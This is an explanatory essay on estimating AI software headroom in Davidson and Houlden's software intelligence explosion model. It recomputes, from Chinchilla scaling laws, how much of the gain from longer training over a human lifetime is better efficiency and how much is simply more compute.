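# Training for longer than a human lifetime: software efficiency or more compute in estimates of AI headroom

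## What do these estimates measure, and why do they start from a human lifetime?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very rapid AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly constant. The idea comes from an older debate about whether machines that can do AI research would set off a runaway process, in which sceptics usually point out that designing and making better chips involves physical work that software cannot speed up much. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, set out the case that the process might not need new chips. By "software" they mean nearly everything apart from hardware, including the network's structure, the learning algorithm, the training data, the fine-tuning after the main training run, and the tools around the finished system.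 Better software gets more out of the same hardware, the resulting system helps to find further improvements, and the cycle repeats.

The most detailed attempt to estimate how far that could go is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. Their simulation begins with ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), meaning AI that can fully automate AI research. As an illustration, they suppose that ASARA replaces every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which multiplies the company's research labour by 900.

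### Compute, efficiency and the need for a ceiling

AI researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. A system's training compute is the total FLOP its developer uses to train it. These totals are very large, so researchers write them in powers of ten, where 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000.

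Software efficiency is how much capability a system gets from a given amount of training compute. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by training compute, so doubling either one doubles effective compute. Developers can use a gain in software efficiency to reach the same capability with less training compute (a downward gain) or to get a more capable system from the same compute (an upward gain). As an example of a downward gain, Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

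Forecasters who simulate a software intelligence explosion have to limit how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden advance their simulation one doubling of software at a time, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. The pace depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so without a limit, infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time.

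In the Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden's middle values are a recent software doubling time of three months and an eightfold speed-up from ASARA, so the first doubling takes about eleven days. With r at 1.2 and their middle value for the benefit of extra researchers working in parallel, each later doubling takes about 3.4 per cent less time than the last. These doubling times add up to about eleven months, by which point software would be infinitely good.

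Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that progress goes to infinity only in simplified models, and that real improvements in software, chip technology and chip production must each level off. Davidson and Houlden therefore add an effective limit, the level beyond which software efficiency can no longer improve. For example, a basic calculator will never match the thinking of a top human expert, whatever program it runs. In their simulation, r, the returns to software research, falls by an equal amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. They concede that real returns might collapse much earlier or hold up until the very end. Under their rule, a closer limit makes r fall faster from the first doubling, so it drops below 1 sooner. Headroom is the distance to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of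 software efficiency.

### The price of a human education

No one has seen a learner at the effective limits. There is, however, one kind of learner that already reaches expert level on what seems to be a modest budget, and it gives forecasters a fixed point partway up. A person who is a capable AI researcher at thirty got there on whatever computation one brain performs in thirty years. Thirty years is about 1e9 seconds, nights included. If the brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second, then human lifetime learning costs

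1e15 FLOP per second × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP.

The number of seconds in a lifetime is not in dispute, but the figure of 1e15 FLOP per second for the brain is much less certain. Its standard source is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. The one he relies on most starts from the brain's synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. A brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 of them, and each receives, on average, somewhere between 0.1 and 1 electrical spikes per second. He prefers these low rates largely because the brain could not supply the energy for much higher ones. Together, these figures give 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses every second.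 In the simplest account, each spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition, so the brain's computation amounts to 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP per second. After allowing for more complicated synapses, for the process that determines whether a neuron fires, and for learning, Carlsmith finds a range of 1e13 to 1e17 plausible.

He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 is needed at under 10 per cent. He also warns against treating these estimates as settled. Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of all 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

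Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build one, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, 1e24 FLOP is probably enough for a human education, given the right software. If the true requirement is smaller, human learning is more efficient than that figure suggests. Based on his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s alone, the lifetime figure could be anywhere from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

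Forecasters used the brain as a yardstick before Davidson and Houlden did. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, wrote a draft report on when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. According to a summary from the research organisation Epoch AI, she treated the brain as a "proof of concept" and asked how much computation went into "training" it. One of her answers was the lifetime anchor, which covers a person's growth from birth to age 32. Another was the evolution anchor, which covers all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, about 1e41 FLOP, or 17 OOMs more than 1e24.

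The lifetime estimate depends heavily on counting from birth. An infant is born with a learning algorithm that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, and the estimate leaves out that search. One defence is that the infant can't inherit much, because, as Davidson and Houlden point out, the brain's learning algorithm has to fit in the genome, which holds no more than about 1e9 bits. A better defence is that they are asking how little compute a training run could use once somebody has the algorithm. Their simulation accounts for the effort of finding algorithms separately, through r.

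Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor was about 1e28 FLOP, four OOMs above the figure in this derivation, and she gave the anchor only 5 per cent of the total weight. But she was estimating something different, the compute needed to train a transformative system with 2020 methods. According to Epoch AI, one reason to expect that to take a lot of compute is that human-made things are generally less efficient than their counterparts in nature.

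### From ASARA to human learning, and from human learning to the limits

Given an estimate of the compute used in human learning, the Forethought paper estimates headroom in two steps. Davidson and Houlden first estimate how much less efficiently ASARA learns than a human. They assume that training ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch thinks the biggest AI lab could manage by the end of the decade. They also assume that ASARA, once trained, does as much useful research per FLOP as a human expert's brain, so they can attribute the whole difference in efficiency to learning.

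It also fits their definition of ASARA. Suppose a lab can run its AI at 1e21 FLOP per second. At 1e15 FLOP per second per brain, that is a million expert equivalents. If the lab has a thousand human researchers, a thousand equivalents can replace each one, which is close to 30 copies at 30 times human speed.

Dividing 1e28 by 1e24 gives a gap of 4 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden call this a "very toy calculation" and widen it to between 2 and 6 OOMs to reflect uncertainty about both ASARA's training compute and the brain's computation. This range looks too narrow, because Carlsmith's range for the brain would fill it alone. If ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP to train, a brain at 1e17 FLOP per second gives a gap of 2 OOMs, and a brain at 1e13 gives 6. That leaves little room for the possibility that training ASARA takes 1e27 or 1e29 FLOP.

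Davidson and Houlden next estimate how far human learning is from the effective limits. They have no measurement to calculate this from, so they list seven ways a learner could improve on a person and guess a multiplier for each. Three involve the data people learn from, and four involve how brains learn and work together. One of the seven is longer training, since people die after a few decades and AI systems need not stop learning then. They guess a factor of 10 to 100,000 for this, the widest range on the list. After combining the multipliers and lowering the top of the range, they put the limits 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning.

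| Distance | Low (OOMs) | High (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| ASARA to human lifetime learning | 2 | 6 |
| Human lifetime learning to effective limits | 4 | 10 |
| ASARA to effective limits | 6 | 16 |

Effective compute for training has lately grown about tenfold a year, so they read 6 to 16 OOMs as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace, without any extra chips. They treat every value in that range as equally likely. They say the estimate "involves a fair amount of guesswork" and single it out as an especially large uncertainty among the many in the paper.

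The two distances in the sum measure efficiency in different senses. The gap between ASARA and a human learner compares how much compute each uses to reach roughly the same skill, which is the downward sense. Davidson and Houlden define the room above human learning in the upward sense, as extra capability from the same training compute. They suspect that the downward room is much smaller because it soon reaches hard limits. For example, nobody could train a human-level system on the computation that GPT-4 uses to process one input. Adding the two distances assumes that an OOM of downward efficiency is equivalent to an OOM of upward efficiency.

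### What "longer" can mean

Training duration can mean the amount of data a learner processes (experience), the time from the start of training to the end (calendar time), or the FLOP the training run uses (total computation). For a human, experience and calendar time are the same, and they determine total computation, because a brain runs at one speed and takes in the world in real time. For an AI system, the three are not tied together in this way.

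Cotra's report has a useful unit here, the "subjective second": the time a model needs to process as much data as a person processes in one second. A person reads about three or four words a second, so for a language model one subjective second is however long it spends on three or four words. If a model runs on a thousand times the brain's FLOP per second and also gets through 3,000 to 4,000 words per second, its computation per subjective second matches a person's. With that unit, two lines of arithmetic keep the meanings apart:

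training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds of experience

calendar time = training compute ÷ FLOP per second of the hardware

If a model uses as much compute per subjective second as a brain, 1e15 FLOP, and trains on a thousand human years of experience, or about 3e10 seconds, the training compute is about 3e25 FLOP. The run would take about five weeks on hardware that delivers 1e19 FLOP per second, and under nine hours on the 1e21 FLOP per second of the imaginary lab above. Both times depend on splitting the work well across many processors, which handle different stretches of the data at once. The faster hardware cuts the calendar time a hundredfold, but the experience and the total FLOP stay the same.

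The Forethought paper uses all three meanings. Davidson and Houlden mean experience when they write that organisms do not live long enough to learn for thousands of years, and total computation when they compare 1e28 FLOP with 1e24. They mean calendar time in an appendix on retraining, where they explain that as progress speeds up, developers have to use some of their software gains to finish each run sooner. Eth and Davidson had already named the months that each new generation might spend in training as one of two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion.

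Headroom is supposed to measure what better software could do with the same training compute. But a learner that runs on as much compute per second as a brain, and studies for 3,000 years instead of a person's 30, uses a hundred times as much compute, 1e26 FLOP instead of 1e24. Why, then, does longer training count as an efficiency gain, and how much of the factor of 10 to 100,000 is only more compute?

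## Where does the figure of 10 to 100,000 times come from?

The upper end of that range comes from a result about language models. In the Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden describe the human brain as "severely undertrained" because it has about 1e14 synapses but takes in only about 1e9 data points over thirty years, if it takes in one per second. That is one data point for every 100,000 synapses. They treat each synapse as the counterpart of a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that make up an AI model. According to a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, developers should train a language model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter.

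By this rule the brain gets two million times too little data. A brain that kept all its synapses and followed the rule would have to live for sixty million years and use two million times as much computation, so the two million is not an efficiency gain. The rule only covers how to split a given amount of computation between a larger model and more data, and the efficiency gain depends on how much computation a bad split wastes. Davidson and Houlden conclude that, if the rule held for brains, a model could match the brain's performance with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less training compute. They list this gain as "10-100,000X", where the 100,000 is the 5 orders of magnitude. They give no calculation for the 10, though they do warn that the best proportions for a brain might be completely different from those for a language model.

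Davidson later explained in an online discussion of the paper that he got the multipliers by asking various people how learning could improve on the brain and how large they guessed each gain to be, then having others review the results. He said readers can see roughly where some of the numbers come from, and he included the one for undertraining. That is fair for the upper end, which anyone can recompute from a published formula.

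### The experiment behind the rule

Developers of language models used to follow different advice. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Models grew as a result, and by early 2022 the largest had hundreds of billions of parameters, and most of these had been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

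Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They argue that the earlier study undervalued data because of how it handled the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers normally lower the learning rate as a run nears its end. Kaplan's group used one schedule for every run, so a model measured partway through still had a high learning rate and performed worse than it would have at the end of a run of that length.

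Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best split of compute between model size and training data. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths and noted which size did best at each level of compute. Second, they fixed the compute at nine levels, from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, and varied the size, and at each level a model of intermediate size did best. Third, they fitted a formula to the results of all the runs. All three methods showed that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with four times the compute should double both.

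Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule at full scale. DeepMind had used 5.76e23 FLOP to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher and an average of 89.8 per cent for human experts. It also beat Gopher on all but four of the 62 tasks in another collection. A bad split between model size and training text therefore wastes compute, although Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this was their only comparison at large scale.

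Later work has mostly upheld the figure of 20 tokens per parameter. The experiments in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found a best ratio close to 20 on a different collection of text, and a re-test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original guidance. Developers often go far beyond this ratio because a small model trained on a great deal of text is cheaper to run. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta's LLaMA-3 8B had roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 and Gopher, which Chinchilla showed to be undertrained, had 1 or 2. By Davidson and Houlden's numbers, the brain has 0.00001 tokens per parameter.

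### The formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next token in a text. A loss of L means that the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of about e^−L, averaged geometrically over many tokens. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, then

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

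training compute ≈ 6ND

Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.69, because text is not completely predictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by its limited training data. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token.

The two penalties are added together, and this matters most for the brain. Making the model enormous can shrink the size penalty to almost nothing, but it does not reduce the data penalty.

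### The brain's performance for less compute

For the brain, with N = 1e14 and D = 1e9, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.007 and a data penalty of 1.240, for a loss of 2.94. Nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from lack of data. The compute is 6 × 1e14 × 1e9 = 6e23 FLOP, which is close to the 1e24 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden use for human lifetime learning, although their figure comes from a separate estimate.

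The next step is to find the cheapest model with the same loss. Its two penalties must also add up to 1.247. Suppose a developer makes a model 1 per cent larger and trains it on 1 per cent less data. The compute stays the same, the size penalty falls by 0.34 per cent of itself, and the data penalty rises by 0.28 per cent of itself. When the split is already the best one, these two changes cancel out:

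0.34 × size penalty = 0.28 × data penalty

The size penalty is therefore 0.563 and the data penalty 0.684. According to the formula, a model with these penalties has about 2.5e8 parameters and is trained on about 8.4e9 tokens. Training it takes about 1.3e19 FLOP. The brain's 6e23 FLOP is about 47,000 times as much, so the downward gain is 4.7 OOMs.

More data plays a small part in the result, although Davidson and Houlden list this item under "not enough data". The smaller model is trained on only about eight times as much data as a person receives, or 250 years' worth at one data point per second, but it is about 390,000 times smaller than the brain. Almost all of the saving comes from removing synapses that, according to the formula, are useless to a learner with so little experience.

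In an appendix to the Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden do the same calculation on a chart, calling it a "naive extrapolation" from the Chinchilla results. They place the brain at 1e14 parameters and 1e24 FLOP, and by eye the gap to the equivalent model that needs the least training compute is over 5 OOMs. They add that Tamay Besiroglu wrote code to do it properly and found 4.5. The hand calculation also falls to 4.5 with a small change, either using the formula's constants before rounding or keeping the rounded constants and using the chart's 1e24 FLOP, which implies about 1.7e9 data points in a lifetime.

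The number of synapses matters more than these details. Carlsmith's range is 1e14 to 1e15. The formula gives almost no credit for extra synapses, so using the higher count adds nearly one OOM of waste. The gain becomes 5.7 OOMs, which is already above the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

### How good is the model that matches the brain?

The model that supposedly equals the brain is very poor. It is slightly smaller than the smallest model for which Hoffmann and colleagues list a best training budget, which has 400 million parameters and uses 8 billion tokens and 1.92e19 FLOP, about one thirty-thousandth of Gopher's compute. The brain's supposed equal has about a seven-hundredth of the parameters of GPT-3, which scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU. With a loss of 2.94, it gives the correct next token a probability of about 5 per cent. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second would use as much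 compute as the model's entire training in three and a half hours.

Taken literally, the formula implies that a person with thirty years of experience performs no better than a language model too weak to do any job. Human experts do better than that, so the brain must have much higher sample efficiency, meaning that it learns far more from each data point than these models learn from each token. This weakens the analogy, because the downward gain depends on matching the two losses, and the formula gets the brain's loss wrong.

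One can patch the calculation by supposing that a brain learns as much from one data point as a language model does from some larger number of tokens, and that the better-proportioned learner has the same talent. The brain then behaves as if it had seen more data, so it is less undertrained and there is less to gain:

| Tokens' worth of learning per data point | Downward gain (OOMs) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 |
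| 10 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 |

The same figures apply if the brain takes in more than one data point per second. The last row gives a gain of about eight times, so the lower end of the range, a factor of 10, is roughly right for a brain with 100,000 times the sample efficiency of the models in the Chinchilla experiment. Davidson and Houlden do not derive it that way, but on this calculation their range covers a very wide span of assumptions about how well brains learn, and the 4 to 5 OOMs correspond to the assumption that brains learn least efficiently.

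### Better performance for the same compute

Now suppose that the learner still uses all 6e23 FLOP. Under the formula, the best split is about 3.3e10 parameters and 3e12 tokens, which gives the learner 1/3,000 as many parameters as the brain and 3,000 lifetimes of experience. Its loss falls from 2.94 to 1.93, and the probability it assigns to the correct next token rises from about 5 per cent to 15 per cent.

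Gopher and Chinchilla each happened to take almost exactly 6e23 FLOP to train, so a model roughly like this learner already exists. The learner resembles Chinchilla with half the parameters and twice the training text.

A lower loss is an upward gain, but it must be converted to a suitable unit before it can be added to a sum of orders of magnitude (OOMs). It can be measured by the compute a brain-like learner would have needed to reach the same loss, which depends on how such a learner would use extra compute.

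A learner that could grow a bigger brain but still died after thirty years would never reach the target loss, because the data penalty from 1e9 data points keeps its loss at 2.93 or above however many synapses it has. By this measure the gain from longer training is infinite, which is not much use in a simulation.

If the brain instead stays the same size and lives longer, it has to cut its data penalty from 1.240 to about 0.232 to reach a loss of 1.93. That takes 4e11 data points, or about 400 lifetimes (12,000 years). Compute rises in proportion, from 6e23 to 2.4e26 FLOP, so the gain is worth 2.6 OOMs. This case most closely matches Davidson and Houlden's remark that organisms don't live long enough to keep learning for thousands of years.

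A third possibility is that the learner's size and lifespan grow in the same proportion, so it always has one data point for every 100,000 synapses. It then reaches the target at about 360 times the brain's size and 360 lifetimes. Compute is proportional to size times data, so the learner uses about 130,000 times as much as the brain does in one lifetime, and the gain is worth 5.1 OOMs. Its ratio of data to synapses is as inefficient as the brain's, so every additional year of training uses more compute than necessary.

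The choice between the last two changes the estimate by 2.5 OOMs, from a gain of about 400 times to about 130,000 times, with the same formula and the same brain. The two figures answer different questions about what a human-like learner would do with more computation, so neither is a mistake. Brains offer little guidance on this, since nobody has ever been able to give a brain more computation.

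### Do the numbers survive a better fit?

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula and could not. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The published formula fitted these runs badly for two reasons. The exponent on data, 0.2849, had been rounded to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 1e11 tokens. The fitting program also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it had found the best constants. A lead author of the original paper confirmed this fault.

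The fault had also produced an awkward inconsistency. The original formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two analyses in the same paper recommend about 20, which is what Chinchilla got. After a proper fit, Besiroglu and colleagues also get about 20. Their version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This version splits the brain's 6e23 FLOP into 7.4e10 parameters and 1.4e12 tokens, almost exactly the same as Chinchilla. The gains, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), are as follows.

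| Constants | Downward gain | Upward gain, longer life only | Upward gain, size and life together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 4.7 | 2.6 (400 lifetimes) | 5.1 |
| Original, unrounded | 4.5 | 2.5 (320 lifetimes) | 4.9 |
| 2024 refit | 4.7 | 2.3 (210 lifetimes) | 4.6 |

The corrections barely change the downward gain. They roughly halve the number of lifetimes in the case where only the lifespan grows, from 400 to 210, but that is a modest change on a scale of orders of magnitude. The disputes about the constants are therefore not a good reason to distrust the 100,000 figure.

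The shape of the formula is a better reason to doubt the figure. Every row of the table assumes that the size and data penalties add, even for a learner with 1e14 parameters, about 6,000 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues warn of "significant uncertainty" in extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. The formula also fitted worst on the runs closest to the brain's situation. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, because their losses were up to 70 per cent higher than those of models with similar compute. The cause is unknown. With those runs included, the constants give a downward gain of about 4.9 OOMs, so the omission makes little difference to the brain's figure. But even 0.4 tokens per parameter is 40,000 times the brain's ratio.

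Another curve through the same experiment shows how much can go wrong over that distance. To estimate the cost of a poor ratio, the researchers behind *Cerebras-GPT* fitted a simple curve to points from the Chinchilla paper. With τ for tokens per parameter, it says that the loss rises above the best achievable by a fraction

0.023 × (ln √(20/τ))²

At one token per parameter the rise is about 5 per cent, so moderately bad proportions raise the loss only slightly. At the brain's ratio the rise is 121 per cent, compared with 52 per cent under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. If the brain's loss were 121 per cent higher, the downward gain would be nearer 7 OOMs than 5. That estimate isn't credible, because a curve of this kind keeps getting steeper indefinitely and the researchers meant it for ratios near 20. Still, two reasonable descriptions of the same runs give estimates for a brain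 that differ by 2 OOMs. *Skaling* (2026), a comparison of such formulas, found that the Chinchilla formula's errors were mostly larger outside the range of the runs used to fit it than inside. In one test they were about three times as large at the far end.

### A downward number in an upward sum

Davidson and Houlden measure the room above human learning in upward gains. But they estimated the gain for undertraining downwards, as the same performance with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less compute.

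A good defence of this is that the simulation converts OOMs into years at the recent growth rate of effective compute, which describes AI models. Developers now train those models with a roughly sensible ratio of data to parameters, or with more data than that. The right unit for an upward gain may therefore be the compute of a well-proportioned model rather than an imaginary long-lived human. In that unit, the brain performs like a model trained with 1.3e19 FLOP, and the well-proportioned learner performs like one trained with 6e23 FLOP. The upward gain is then 4.7 OOMs, the same as the downward gain.

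The equality holds inside the formula, where each OOM of compute is worth the same whether a developer saves it or spends it. It also depends on the formula treating the brain as a weak predictor of text. A run of 1.3e19 FLOP only has to match that weak predictor, so the calculation doesn't reach the hard limits that Davidson and Houlden expect on downward savings. It is much harder to believe that the same run, which uses only as much computation as the brain does in three and a half hours, could produce an expert AI researcher. If downward savings for a real expert stop well short of 4.7 OOMs, the downward calculation is no longer a guide to the upward one.

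The distinction also raised a problem for one of the paper's reasons for doubting its own large range, which was that such gains would be far larger than anything in the historical record. Epoch AI had found that the compute needed for GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs over three years, and had no examples of much bigger gains over any period. In the online discussion soon after the paper came out, a reader asked whether this meant the compute needed to reach GPT-2's level of performance. If so, the reader pointed out, it was progress downwards, where the paper itself expects less room, and upward progress is harder to measure.

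Davidson replied that he hadn't appreciated this. He said that Epoch had looked for progress at fixed levels of capability, and that he knew of no data on upward gains. He accepted that the point weakened the argument against a high upper bound. That seems right, although the absence of upward measurements is not evidence that upward gains have been large.

He also suggested measuring them by using the compute that GPT-2 or GPT-3 used to train the best model that today's methods allow, then extrapolating the scaling curves of that time to see how much compute the older methods would have needed to match it. This is the same procedure as the upward calculation for the brain, and it would raise the same difficulty, because someone would have to decide whether the older developers would have spent the extra compute on larger models, more data or both. For GPT-3 there is at least a record of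 what they were doing, since the advice of 2020 set out how to divide each extra OOM. There is no such record for a brain, and the answer ranges from 2.3 OOMs for a longer life to 5.1 for a longer life with a larger brain.

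## When is longer training an efficiency gain, and when is it only more compute?

Brains don't show how they would use more computation, but a forecaster still has to account for the benefit of longer training. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by training compute, so when a learner that trains for longer performs as if its effective compute had grown tenfold, the forecaster has to decide how much of that gain to attribute to each factor.

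An Epoch AI essay on software progress uses a graph to separate efficiency gains from added compute, with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Each way of building AI gives a rising line. A developer who builds the same kind of model with more compute moves along that line. Better software creates a new line to the left of the old one, because each level of capability now takes less compute. The horizontal distance between the lines is the efficiency gain. If the lines are parallel and a factor of ten apart, a developer can reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, or use the same compute to reach a capability that would have taken ten times as much with the old software. If the lines are not parallel, these two factors can differ.

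Whether a learner's thousand years of experience count as an efficiency gain or only as more compute depends on how the learner got that experience.

### The same learner, living longer

Suppose a person could study for 1,000 years instead of 30, with the same brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second. The education would take about 33 times as much computation, 3.3e25 FLOP instead of 1e24, and the person would presumably know much more at the end. But the brain would learn in the same way as before, so the improvement would come only from more compute and the efficiency gain would be zero.

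That conclusion assumes that the line is the brain's own. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models lets us instead compare the long-lived brain with a well-proportioned model that performs equally well. As before, this comparison treats synapses as parameters and assumes one data point per second.

| Length of life | Compute the brain uses (FLOP) | Compute a well-proportioned model needs to match it (FLOP) | Ratio |
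|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 6e23 | 1.3e19 | 47,000 |
| 1,000 years | 2e25 | 7e21 | 2,800 |
| 300,000 years | 6e27 | 1.6e26 | 37 |

A brain that learns for 1,000 years instead of 30 uses 33 times as much compute, but a well-proportioned model needs about 560 times as much to keep up with it. Measured against such models, the brain appears to have become 17 times more efficient, although it works exactly as it did before. The apparent gain comes from spending more compute, which improves the brain's poor ratio of data to synapses.

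The bottom row matters for the forecast because it uses almost as much compute as the 1e28 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden assume for ASARA. They calculated the gain from fixing undertraining at a human budget of 1e24 FLOP, then added it to the headroom of a lab with 10,000 times as much compute. If a brain-like learner used the lab's budget to train for longer, better proportions could cut the compute it needs by a factor of 37, compared with 47,000 at the human budget. The total headroom, measured in the compute of well-proportioned models, doesn't shrink, because 10,000 times the compute is worth about 7 OOMs instead of 4 to a learner so short of data. But most of the gain that counts as better software at the human budget counts as the effect of more compute at the lab's.

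### The same budget, spread thinner

If the compute stays at 1e24 FLOP but the learner gets 1,000 years of experience, each second of experience can use only 3e13 FLOP, one thirty-third of what a brain uses. The obvious way to do this is with a smaller network. Any capability the learner gains comes from software, because the compute hasn't changed.

Under the Chinchilla formula, a smaller network trained for longer gets nearly all the benefit of the extra data without extra compute, although a network with 3 per cent of the capacity might have been unable to use that data. A brain with its full set of synapses and 30 years of data has a loss of 2.94, and a thousand years of data lowers this to 2.16. Removing 97 per cent of the synapses, so that the thousand years take no more compute than the original 30, gives a loss of 2.18.

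This result depends on the formula's prediction that a brain has far more synapses than it can use, and nobody has tested the formula at anything near that size. The evidence for it is good at ordinary model sizes, where Chinchilla outperformed Gopher.

### A learner that does not level off

The hard case is an algorithm whose advantage appears only after long training. Suppose the old algorithm learns quickly for thirty years and slowly after that, while a new one matches it at thirty years and improves faster from then on. Say each tenfold increase in compute beyond 1e24 FLOP adds one point of capability for the old algorithm and two for the new one.

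| Compute (FLOP) | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Compute the old one needs to match the new | Apparent software gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 0 | 0 | 1e24 | none |
| 1e25 | 1 | 2 | 1e26 | 10 times |
| 1e26 | 2 | 4 | 1e28 | 100 times |
| 1e27 | 3 | 6 | 1e30 | 1,000 times |

Two researchers who test the same pair of algorithms, one at 1e24 FLOP and the other at 1e27, will correctly measure efficiency gains that differ by a factor of a thousand. If the old algorithm stopped improving, no amount of compute would let it match the new one, and the gain would be infinite.

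The split of credit for a combined change is also ambiguous, because it depends on which part is counted first. Suppose a developer moves from the old algorithm at 1e24 FLOP to the new one at 1e26 and gains 4 points. If she changes the algorithm first, the algorithm adds nothing and the compute adds all 4 points. If she adds the compute first, each adds 2. The usual compromise is the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that averages each part's contribution over the possible orders. Here it gives the algorithm 1 point and the compute 3.

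An algorithm's efficiency advantage can grow with the amount of compute used. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models using the LSTM, the standard design until about 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the Transformer's avoidable loss by about 19 per cent and the LSTM's by about 14 per cent. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the fitted lines to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3e22 FLOP gives even an older style of Transformer an advantage of about 350 times.

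They also show that the measured rate of software progress depends on which models are used for comparison. In a series of Transformers with a modern refinement, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs. When compared with Transformers without the refinement, the same series is consistently about twice as efficient.

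Davidson and Houlden allow for this in one of their inputs. In the Forethought paper, they cut r, the returns to software research, from about 3 to 1.7, partly because researchers may recently have been finding algorithms that work only at each new scale of hardware, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips won't reach new scales. They don't make a similar cut to the multiplier for longer training, although it is the item on their list that most obviously depends on scale.

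### Holding the FLOP fixed

One way to tell whether longer training is an efficiency gain is to compare the longer-trained learner with whatever the developer would otherwise have trained on the same total FLOP. If the longer-trained learner is still better, the difference comes from software; otherwise, longer training was only more compute.

The person who lives for 1,000 years on a full-sized brain fails the test, because that life can't fit within 1e24 FLOP. The thinner learner passes if it does better at all. The learner that never levels off fails at 1e24 FLOP but passes at 1e26, so the test needs a specified compute budget. For a forecast in which compute stays constant after ASARA, the relevant budget is the lab's.

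The total should also include the compute used by any other model that the learner learned from. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. Researchers usually leave out the teacher's compute, which makes the gain look much larger. Even by that count, a lab whose largest model took 1e25 FLOP can use distillation only to match that model with less compute, not to get a better model out of 1e25 FLOP. Davidson and Houlden define headroom above human learning as getting better models from the same compute, so these savings shouldn't count towards it. The same goes for a learner whose thousand years of experience came from another AI, unless the total includes the FLOP that produced the material.

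Developers train some small models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends because this saves compute when the models are run. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives LLaMA-3 8B as an example. By the Chinchilla formula, a model trained at the recommended ratio could have matched LLaMA-3 8B with between a half and a sixth of the training compute, depending on whether one uses the original constants or the 2024 refit. But that model would have had three or four times as many parameters, so it would have needed three or four times as much compute for every token it produced.

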